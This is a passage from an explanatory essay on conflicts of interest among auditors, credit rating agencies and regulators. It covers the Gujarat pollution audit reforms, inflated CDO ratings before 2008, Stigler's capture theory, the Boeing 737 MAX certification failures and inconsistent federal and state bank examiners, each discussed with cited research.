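Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the numbers, but the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor with no fear of being caught would have earned more by taking the raise and still inventing the numbers. With back-checks alone, clients would still have preferred lenient auditors, and with random assignment alone, the old fee would not have covered the cost of the measurements. These are reasonable economic arguments for keeping the changes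 together, but the trial did not test them.

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions, and the state limits what garages can charge. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Competition normally pushes businesses to give customers what they want, and these customers wanted their cars to pass. This was not an experiment, and places with many garages may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that limiting the fee is not enough to prevent lenient testing if a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere.

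The Gujarat trial is weaker evidence about the unconscious bias that Bazerman and colleagues saw in company auditors. An auditor who invents a reading knows it, and can stop when it no longer pays. One who sincerely takes a generous view of an ambiguous account may not respond the same way, and no instrument can show what the right answer was. The old system in Gujarat was also so corrupt that it left a lot of room for improvement, and reforming a less corrupt market might achieve less.

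### More inspections did less than expected

The same researchers ran a second trial alongside the first, on a larger group of plants that included many of the same ones. They hired recently retired staff of the pollution board to carry out extra inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Inspections doubled from about two to four per plant each year, and the board cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

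In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the full analysis, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) suggest that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. The trial sent them to plants at random. When the board chose, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. In an earlier version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits imposed about half as much in penalties and other burdens on the plant as one in the comparison group, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

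Random back-checks still made sense because they put every auditor at risk, and any false reading could count against an auditor. Random inspections were different because they usually reached plants that the board was unlikely to punish severely, whatever the inspector found.

Honest audits and extra inspections could have effects of the same size on pollution, because the margin of error on the audit trial's 0.21 includes the 0.1 for inspections. The results therefore also don't show that only honest audits reduce pollution.

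### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012. It took effect only in January 2015 because the High Court, which had created the audits, had to agree to the change. That March the board introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and J-PAL reports that plants now pay a fixed fee for the audit. In April 2020 the board was still planning to assign auditors at random, according to *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice on the website of the compliance company Simpliance.

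The approved plan also included back-checks by academic experts, but by 2019 the board had not started them. Its own officials looked over the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the board lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors influenced it. The researchers had not recommended the accuracy bonus. Gujarat therefore adopted random assignment and a fixed fee without back-checks or a bonus, a combination the trial never tested.

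There is little evidence on how well this works. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG), the country's national auditor, examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, says that only six estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some auditors' readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors. The board had not questioned the auditors about the missing estimates.

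This suggests that nobody was checking the auditors closely. The board was badly short of staff, and the state abolished 223 of its posts in 2018. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it oversaw under the main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it took rose by only a quarter. The mismatched readings do not prove that auditors had gone back to inventing numbers. The sample was small and included power stations and refineries, unlike the plants in the trial, and CAG does not say whether the mismatched readings were too low.

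Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered copying Gujarat but did not. Unlike Gujarat, they had no system of outside auditors to reform. In 2025, the national government issued rules for environmental audits across India. Auditors are assigned at random and may not have financial, family or previous consulting ties to the project, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains.

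However, if an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's prevails. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique from Law and Other Things, objects that this makes the private audits merely advisory. How much harm this precedence does depends on whether officials know more about a plant's pollution than auditors do. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information was poor.

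## Credit rating agencies before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, because the party they evaluated chose and paid them. An engineer can check an auditor's chimney reading by repeating it ten days later. But a credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay over several years, so it can take that long to find out whether the agency was right.

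Companies and governments borrow by selling bonds, which promise the buyer interest and the money back at the end. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business of rating how likely borrowers are to keep that promise. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, AAA is the best rating, followed by AA, A, BBB and so on down to D for default. Plus and minus signs mark smaller steps, called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or above are investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or junk. According to Fitch's estimates, reported in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009), 0.19% of corporate bonds initially rated AAA default within ten years, compared with 3.74% of those initially rated BBB and about 35% of those initially rated B−.

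Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that bond issuers want high ratings because these lower the interest they pay, while investors, who use the ratings for free, want accurate ones.

### Why investors depended on ratings

Ratings saved investors from having to study tens of thousands of securities themselves, but the law also gave investors reasons to care about ratings. Many pension funds and money market funds could buy only securities with good ratings. Banks and insurers had to hold capital, which is their owners' money, to absorb possible losses, and the amount depended on ratings. Under the international Basel rules, a bank needed half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. A high rating was therefore useful even to a buyer who doubted it.

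These rules created a market for repackaged debt. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) point out in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that an investor who may not buy risky B-rated loans can still buy a AAA security backed by a pool of them. They doubt that regulation fully explains the demand for AAA securities, because money market funds could also buy AA securities and hardly any were offered. Some investors may have thought of AAA as riskless and everything else as risky.

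This repackaging of debt, known as structured finance, became the agencies' most lucrative business. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products and 32% from rating corporate bonds. Its revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to about $2.3 billion in 2007. Around 60% of structured products worldwide had a AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

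### Making safe securities from risky ones

Coval and colleagues explain the method with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim pays $1 only if both bonds pay, and the senior claim pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim defaults 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and the junior claim 19% of the time. The total expected loss is still 20 cents, but the junior claim now bears 19 cents of it.

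These claims are called tranches, and a security that divides a pool of debts this way is a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). A bank can repeat the process with the junior tranches. If it pools two of them from separate CDOs and divides the pool again, the new senior tranche fails only when both junior tranches do, which happens 3.6% of the time, so it is safer than any of the original bonds. A CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

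All of this relies on the bonds not defaulting together. If each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation between their defaults is ρ, then

P(both default) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

Consider a pool of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, whose senior tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of that loss is 1% if the correlation between defaults is 0, 2.8% if it is 0.2, and 10%, the same as for a single bond, if it is 1. Agencies had never needed to estimate this correlation for ordinary corporate bonds because they rated each one separately.

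### How one agency stretched its ratings

A bank assembling a CDO usually knew what rating to expect, because the agencies gave away their rating software. It could adjust the deal until the software produced the rating the bank wanted. If the agency's analysts still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each deal, the data showed how much of the pool the agency's own credit model would allow to be rated AAA. The average was 63.4%, but the agency rated 75.5% AAA. That is 12.1 percentage points higher, or almost a fifth more AAA debt than the model supported. The gap was largest in the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, where the model allowed 42.6% and the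 agency gave 69.4%.

Adjustments to the rating model's results seem to have made the ratings worse, since the deals with the largest adjustments later suffered more downgrades. The agencies said that a committee decided each rating and considered factors the model left out, such as insurance and the manager's experience. Such factors can justify overriding a model, but they explained very little of the adjustments.

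Griffin and Tang also found that the agency was not applying its published standard for AAA. Until about April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met the limit on default risk for that rating, and about 92% met only the limit for AA. After that, nearly all new deals complied, although Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. They calculated that if the agency had followed its model and its standards, the tranches it rated AAA would have averaged BBB.

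A second comparison is between two groups of analysts within a rating agency. One group rated new CDOs and dealt with the banks, while a surveillance group monitored the deals afterwards. Both used the same model. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares the two groups' assumptions for 355 CDOs, using surveillance reports from within 180 days of the rating. The surveillance group assumed default correlations about 15% higher on average. It also rated the underlying debts at least one notch lower in 36.8% of deals, and at least one notch higher in only 9.9%.

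The gap existed before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007, and it also appeared in deals whose pools were already complete when the agency rated them. Deals with a larger rise in assumed correlation were more likely to have their AAA tranches downgraded later, so the surveillance group's figures were the better ones. By those figures, about a fifth of the deals had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for AAA. Griffin and Tang found no sign that the agency acted on this, but they checked only up to the surveillance report.

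This is good evidence of a conflict of interest, because the firm, model and deals were the same and the main difference was who dealt with the clients. The agencies rejected that interpretation. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. The SEC had reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few damaging ones, though in one of them an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

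### Shopping, catering and competition

Ratings inflation, meaning ratings higher than the risk justifies, can happen even if every agency is honest. An issuer can ask several agencies for their opinion and use only the most favourable, which is known as rating shopping. The published ratings will then be too high on average, because they come from whichever agency happened to be most optimistic. In catering, by contrast, the agency lowers its own standards to keep the client.

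In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012) found that 84.7% of CDO debt rated AAA by Moody's or S&P also had a rating from the other agency. This suggests that shopping was not the main problem, because if it had been, most CDOs would have carried a single flattering rating. Deals with both ratings also did worse than deals with only one.

Both Moody's and S&P's assumptions are available for 724 CDOs. They differed on average by 30% on how likely the underlying debts were to default and by 58% on correlation, yet the two agencies' AAA tranches were usually exactly the same size. When Moody's assumptions supported 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P tended to allow about 4% more than its own model supported. The agency that was initially more pessimistic about a deal later downgraded it more than the other did. This suggests that the agencies had noticed real differences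 in risk and set them aside to match each other.

Benmelech and Dlugosz also found some evidence of ratings shopping. In their sample of 30,499 tranches, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than comparable tranches with two or more. But their data stop in January 2008, before most of the downgrades, and only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating. The sample consisted of securities that went into CDOs, most of which were not CDOs themselves, so shopping may have mattered more for CDOs.

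Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave higher corporate bond ratings where Fitch, their smaller rival, had a larger share of the market, although many policymakers thought more competition was the solution. Those ratings were also less closely related to bond yields and predicted default less accurately. Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large.

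One explanation is that a good reputation is worth less to an agency that expects to lose business to rivals anyway. Another is that Fitch did well in industries where default was hard to predict, but Becker and Milbourn found that accounting ratios predicted default just as well there. The causal claim is still open to question. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined it because Fitch's growth was not random. The effect also varies by rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

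### When 5% turns out to be 6%

Even an agency with no wish to please anyone could have got CDOs badly wrong. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* gives an example from a book by Robert Pozen. A bank pools 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 or nothing and has a 5% chance of default, independently of the others. It sells 100 tranches. The first pays only if no mortgage defaults, the second if at most one does, and so on. The tenth tranche therefore fails if ten or more mortgages default, which has the probability

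P(fail) = Σₖ₌₁₀¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k mortgages out of 100. With p at 5%, this gives 2.82%. The bank then collects 100 of these tenth tranches from 100 different pools, and divides them in the same way. Putting 2.82% into the formula as the new p gives 0.05%, which would be safe enough for a AAA rating by Fitch's figures.

Now suppose that the true risk of default was 6%.

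| | If mortgages default 5% of the time | If they default 6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One mortgage | 5% | 6% |
| Tenth tranche, first pooling | 2.82% | 7.75% |
| Tenth tranche, second pooling | 0.05% | 24.7% |

An error of one percentage point makes the final security about 450 times as risky. In the second pool, the bank expected about three of the 100 tranches to fail, far fewer than the ten needed to cause a loss. With the higher risk, it should expect almost eight, so the number can easily reach ten by chance.

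The example understates the risk of real mortgages because it assumes that they default independently. A nationwide fall in house prices hurts many homeowners at once. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each, with a 5% default risk and a correlation of 20% within each pool. They combined the middle tranches of the pools, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, into a CDO-squared. The middle tranche of the CDO-squared qualified for a AAA rating. When they raised the correlation to 60%, that tranche lost a quarter of its expected value and its rating fell to C, close to the bottom of the scale. Raising the default risk to 10% instead halved its value. The tranche above it, which took losses only beyond 12%, kept its AAA rating in both cases, so AAA securities were not all equally at risk.

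Many mortgage CDOs were effectively CDO-squareds, because they contained tranches of earlier mortgage pools. They were also poorly diversified. In a sample that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, the average CDO held about 70% of its assets in securities backed by home loans and another 19% in tranches of other CDOs exposed to housing. About three-quarters of the holdings dated from 2005 and 2006.

Lending to subprime borrowers, those with poor credit, had only recently become common, so the rating agencies had little history from which to estimate the risk. In March 2007 an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its ratings if house prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. Fitch answered that its model would break down completely.

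### How much each failure explains

By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample of 916 CDOs were still AAA, while 31.2% had dropped to CC and 3.9% to D. If the agency had followed its own rules, the tranches would have started at about BBB on average, so the incentive failure explains a large part of the error in the initial ratings. But CC is far below BBB, and for so many tranches to fall that far at once, the model's assumptions about housing must also have been badly wrong.

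The same agencies also rated corporate bonds, and issuers paid for those ratings too. During the 2001–02 recession, the average downgrade of a corporate bond was 1.8 notches. For structured products, it was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. The issuer-pays model alone cannot explain the difference. Much of it probably arose because CDOs magnified small errors, though CDOs were also harder for outsiders to check, which made inflated ratings easier to hide.

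Banks also lost heavily on securities they had helped to create. By October 2008, CDOs of this kind had cost Citigroup $34.1 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. The banks would probably not have kept so many if everyone involved had known what they were worth. Bankers could collect their bonuses years before the losses arrived, however, which weakens this evidence. But regulators had also tied capital rules to these ratings, and regulators had nothing to gain from a AAA label on a bad security.

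The two failures are hard to separate completely, because an agency that earns money from AAA ratings has little reason to question an assumption that produces more of them. The surveillance group gives some idea of what less conflicted analysts would have done. Its analysts assumed about 15% more correlation than their colleagues did, whereas the collapse in Coval et al.'s simulation came from tripling it. Removing the conflict of interest would probably have shrunk the AAA tranches and reduced losses, but independent analysts with the same model and the same history of rising house prices would still have missed most of the danger.

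### Did issuer-pays make ratings worse?

Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. During the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, by Jiang, Stanford and Xie, compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. At first Moody's ratings were higher. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain the increase, because it was measured against Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

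A higher rating can be just as accurate, however. A company that pays an agency may also give it private information, which could justify a better rating if the company is sound. Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same changes and found that, after an agency switched to charging issuers, its ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of an agency that still charged investors. The agency also tended to give its more optimistic ratings to companies that later made higher profits.

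Both findings could be right. Jiang and colleagues show that the payment changed the ratings, and Bonsall's results suggest that investors in the 1970s got better information as a result. That benefit does not carry over easily to CDOs, where Griffin and Tang compared the final ratings with the agency's own model and found that the model was the better guide. Stock analysts and published accounts also provide a check on corporate bond ratings, but CDOs had very little of either.

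### What happened to reform

In 2010 the U.S. Senate voted to have a board assign a rating agency to each new structured product. The final Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed that summer, instead required the SEC to study the problem and develop an alternative to letting issuers choose and pay their raters, but issuers still do both. *The Reciprocal Oversight Problem* (Manns, 2015) describes how resistance from the agencies and indecision among regulators led to the most important reforms being abandoned or watered down.

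Manns argues that governments are poorly placed to discipline the agencies because the agencies also rate government debt. An agency can threaten a downgrade, and a government can threaten tougher regulation. In good times, neither has much reason to interrupt a boom that brings fees to the agencies and taxes to the government.

Having a board assign raters would have dealt with both shopping and catering, and random assignment was part of the package that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. But the board's choice would make no difference if every agency on the list used a model that ignored falling house prices. Dodd-Frank led to a rule that issuers disclose which agencies they approached, which helps investors spot shopping but does little about catering, where an agency quietly matches its rival.

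Another option is to have investors pay for ratings again. Griffin and colleagues cite a study by Xia in which S&P's corporate ratings improved when the agency faced competition from Egan-Jones, a rater paid by investors. So competition may help when the new rival does not depend on issuers. But ratings are easy to share, and few investors will pay for ratings they can get for free.

The threat of punishment has not been enough either. Moody's and S&P both reached large settlements with the U.S. government over their pre-crisis ratings and promised to keep business concerns out of their work. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana tested whether they kept that promise by studying loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's rating falls. For example, one downgrade could have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year on a $2.25 billion loan. The agencies were 26% less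 likely to downgrade a client in a given quarter when the downgrade would cost the client one standard deviation more.

The pattern also held when commodity prices crashed and everyone could see which companies were in trouble, which suggests that companies with more to lose were not just better at hiding bad news. The pattern was much the same from 2001 to 2016, with no improvement after the settlements. The banks that made these loans charged extra for the inflated ratings, then sold the loans faster, to mutual funds and other investors who seemed less aware of the problem.

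### Private credit

The current worry is private credit, or loans that investment funds and other lenders make outside the banks and public bond markets. Many of these loans have private ratings, which the agency shows only to the parties involved. In June 2026, The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reported on research that found that the ratings behind a growing part of this $1.8 trillion market systematically understate risk.

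Life insurers are large buyers of private credit. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state insurance regulators, is planning tighter solvency rules for $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit, including new checks on ratings, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026). *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the NAIC is also examining the credit risk of the data centres that insurers finance.

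The rated note feeder resembles the repackaging of the 2000s. An insurer lends to a vehicle that invests in a private credit fund, and receives notes with a credit rating in return. The insurer then needs less capital than if it held a share of the fund directly. *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from Moody's that these structures carry untested credit risk. Moody's competes for rating work, so it is not neutral, but nobody knows how such notes would perform in a severe downturn.

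Making investors pay for ratings might not help. An insurer that needs less capital when the notes it holds are rated highly also has a reason to prefer a generous agency. Its policyholders would bear the risk, but they have no say in who rates the notes.

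## Regulators captured by the industries they supervise

For more than fifty years, economists have argued that industries often end up controlling the agencies meant to supervise them. Regulators should be harder to influence than rating agencies, because companies usually cannot dismiss them and regulators can punish companies. It is hard to tell how often industries control them anyway, because a captured regulator and a mistaken one can make the same decision.

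### Stigler's theory

In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, published "The Theory of Economic Regulation", in which he described regulation as something an industry buys. A government can pay the industry subsidies, keep out new competitors or fix prices. In return, the industry can offer politicians votes, campaign money and good jobs after they leave office. The usual view at the time was that governments regulate to correct market failures.

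Customers lose from the trade but have difficulty stopping it. Suppose a rule that keeps out new competitors costs ten million customers $5 a year each and earns five companies an extra $10 million each. The customers lose as much in total as the companies gain, but few of them will write to a politician over $5, while each company can afford a lobbyist. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to Mancur Olson, another economist, who had explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones.

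In "The Theory of Economic Regulation", Stigler concluded that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His idea is now called "regulatory capture", although he never used that phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete. This pattern fits the theory but falls far short of showing that industries usually control their regulators. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket praises the article but lists overclaiming first among its five main weaknesses.

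### What would prove capture

Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that this makes capture far too easy to find, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off.

Large American textile mills stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. The economist Kip Viscusi thought they had come to like the rule because it made it expensive for new competitors to enter the business. That may be true, but Carpenter and Moss point out that American laws are hard to change in any case, and that the public may have supported the limits.

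Carpenter and Moss say a claim of capture needs an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong. It must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. These requirements exclude failures with other causes, such as the SEC's failure to stop Bernard Madoff's fraud, where investigators found no corrupt link.

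Carpenter and Moss admit that the standard will miss some real cases. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it exceptionally demanding and notes that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. The closest may be the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could enter the American market, but Carpenter and Moss have doubts about the proof even in that case.

They also distinguish between strong and weak capture. If a safety rule would save 100 lives a year, and industry pressure weakens it until it saves 60, the rule is weakly captured. Abolishing it would still lead to 60 more deaths a year. Capture is strong only when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Weak capture is a reason to repair the regulator, whereas Stigler and many of his followers saw capture as a reason to deregulate.

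### Cultural capture

Regulators can also come to favour an industry without wanting anything from it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) suggests that this happened to American bank regulators before 2008. In his view, people are more easily persuaded by those they see as members of their own group, those with higher status, and those they know socially. Bankers and their lawyers could be all three to a bank regulator.

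Kwak relies mostly on laboratory evidence. In one experiment, researchers awarded "stars" to some participants after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. In another, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random.

He also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial company. One of its executives introduced himself to someone he thought was from the bureau. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the company's existing regulator.

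Who joins an agency may partly explain why industry captures it. Before 2010 no federal bank regulator had consumer protection as its main job, so people who cared most about consumers had little reason to work for one. Kwak contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who want to protect the environment.

Cultural capture resembles the unconscious bias that Bazerman and colleagues described in company auditors, so bans on gifts and bribes do not prevent it. It is also very hard to prove, because many economists sincerely thought that looser financial rules would make credit cheaper, and a regulator might have reached that view without ever meeting a banker. Kwak (2016) concedes this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. The experiments show that group loyalty and status can sway people, but they do not measure how much loyalty and status changed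 bank regulation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner meets US safety rules before it can carry passengers. The FAA delegates many of the checks to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees belong to a unit that works under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers. The unit had about 1,000 members in 2024, according to Niles's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*.

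The 737 MAX was an update of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which affected the plane's stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

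In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, until the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff published in September 2020, describes how one of Boeing's delegated employees agreed in 2013 to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, not as a new function. Boeing feared that a new function would bring more FAA scrutiny and pilot training, which would raise its costs.

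Four delegated employees knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2016, another delegated employee asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, as later happened in both crashes. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about the test result, and says the employee who raised the 2016 concerns did not report them to the agency either.

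Not all of this broke the rules; Boeing had no obligation to share the simulator result, for instance. But in Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee blamed the FAA's part in the disaster on "regulatory capture". Some of its evidence came from FAA officials, who described cases in which managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, including one about lightning protection on another plane, the 787. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan". But a separate Senate Commerce Committee inquiry, under a Republican chairman, also found improper influence. It concluded that Boeing had interfered with simulator tests of pilots'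 reactions when the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process handled new technology in old aircraft models badly. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the ODA structure did not make Boeing's delegated employees independent enough.

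By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the public interest is unusually clear in this case, and documents show that Boeing wanted to avoid scrutiny. It is less clear that the FAA certified MCAS because it was captured. A captured agency would have known about the danger and let it pass, whereas the FAA lacked important facts because Boeing had not shared them. The overruling of experts is better evidence of capture, but it happened in other decisions. The arrangement that failed with MCAS made the FAA depend on people whom Boeing paid and promoted.

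That arrangement has survived. A 2021 FAA review found that Boeing's culture still seemed to discourage members of the unit from speaking openly to the agency, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases involving alleged pressure on unit members. A 2020 law allows larger penalties.

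Boeing then reorganised the unit. An expert panel said in 2024 that this had reduced the opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. But Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024) notes that Boeing's managers still controlled unit members' salaries and furlough rankings.

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years. That September it proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 planes. It had taken that job away in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. The inspector general's website lists two of the office's 14 recommendations as still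 open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing models.

Under the 2025 arrangement, Boeing and the FAA issue the certificates in alternate weeks. If the calendar alone decides who inspects a plane, comparing the faults found in Boeing's weeks with those found in the FAA's would show whether Boeing's employees are more lenient. Economists have used a similar schedule to compare bank examiners.

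### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks can get their licence from the federal government or from a state. A state-licensed bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of the smaller, healthy state banks, every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from opening branches or buying other banks.

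Simply comparing banks with different regulators would be misleading, because a risky bank may pick a lenient one. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this by comparing ratings of the same bank under both examiners, from 1996 to 2010. In simplified form, they estimated

R(i, t) = aᵢ + qₜ + β · F(i, t) + error

where R is the rating of bank i in quarter t, aᵢ is that bank's usual rating and qₜ captures conditions affecting all banks in that quarter. F is 1 if the examiner was federal and 0 if it came from the state, so β is the difference the examiner makes.

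The schedule makes β believable. A bank is as likely to be in worse shape when the state examiner arrives as when the federal examiner does, so over thousands of examinations these differences should cancel out. β then reflects the difference in how strictly federal and state examiners judge the same bank, along with any changes the bank makes because of who is examining it.

Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of its typical variation over time.

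| Share of rating changes made by | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the score for management, which leaves the most room for judgment. On average, ratings worsened after federal examinations and partly recovered after state ones. Banks also seemed to prepare for the stricter federal examiners, since profits and reported bad loans began to change in the two quarters before a federal visit. Agarwal and colleagues think this preparation makes their estimate of the gap too low. But federal examiners might also have lowered ratings in advance because they expected state examiners to be lenient, which would make the gap look larger than if each worked alone.

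Banks were more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated them much more harshly than state examiners had. A gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40% higher risk. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. These are correlations, and a stricter examiner is not always a better one, because some bank failures may be acceptable if they come with useful lending. But Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks' lending grew more slowly under federal examiners.

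State examiners seem to have been lenient mainly because they worried about the local economy. When unemployment in a state rose by one standard deviation, the gap widened by about half. States that spent less of their budgets on training also had more lenient examiners. An earlier version of the paper (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) attributed part of the gap to capture by local industry, but in the later version, measures of corruption explained very little of it.

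Fees may still have influenced the state agencies, which charge larger banks more and were especially lenient with them. The Fed and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. But larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the extra leniency fits all the explanations. An examiner who is lenient to protect local jobs is not captured in Stigler's sense, though the bank benefits just as much.

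### The revolving door

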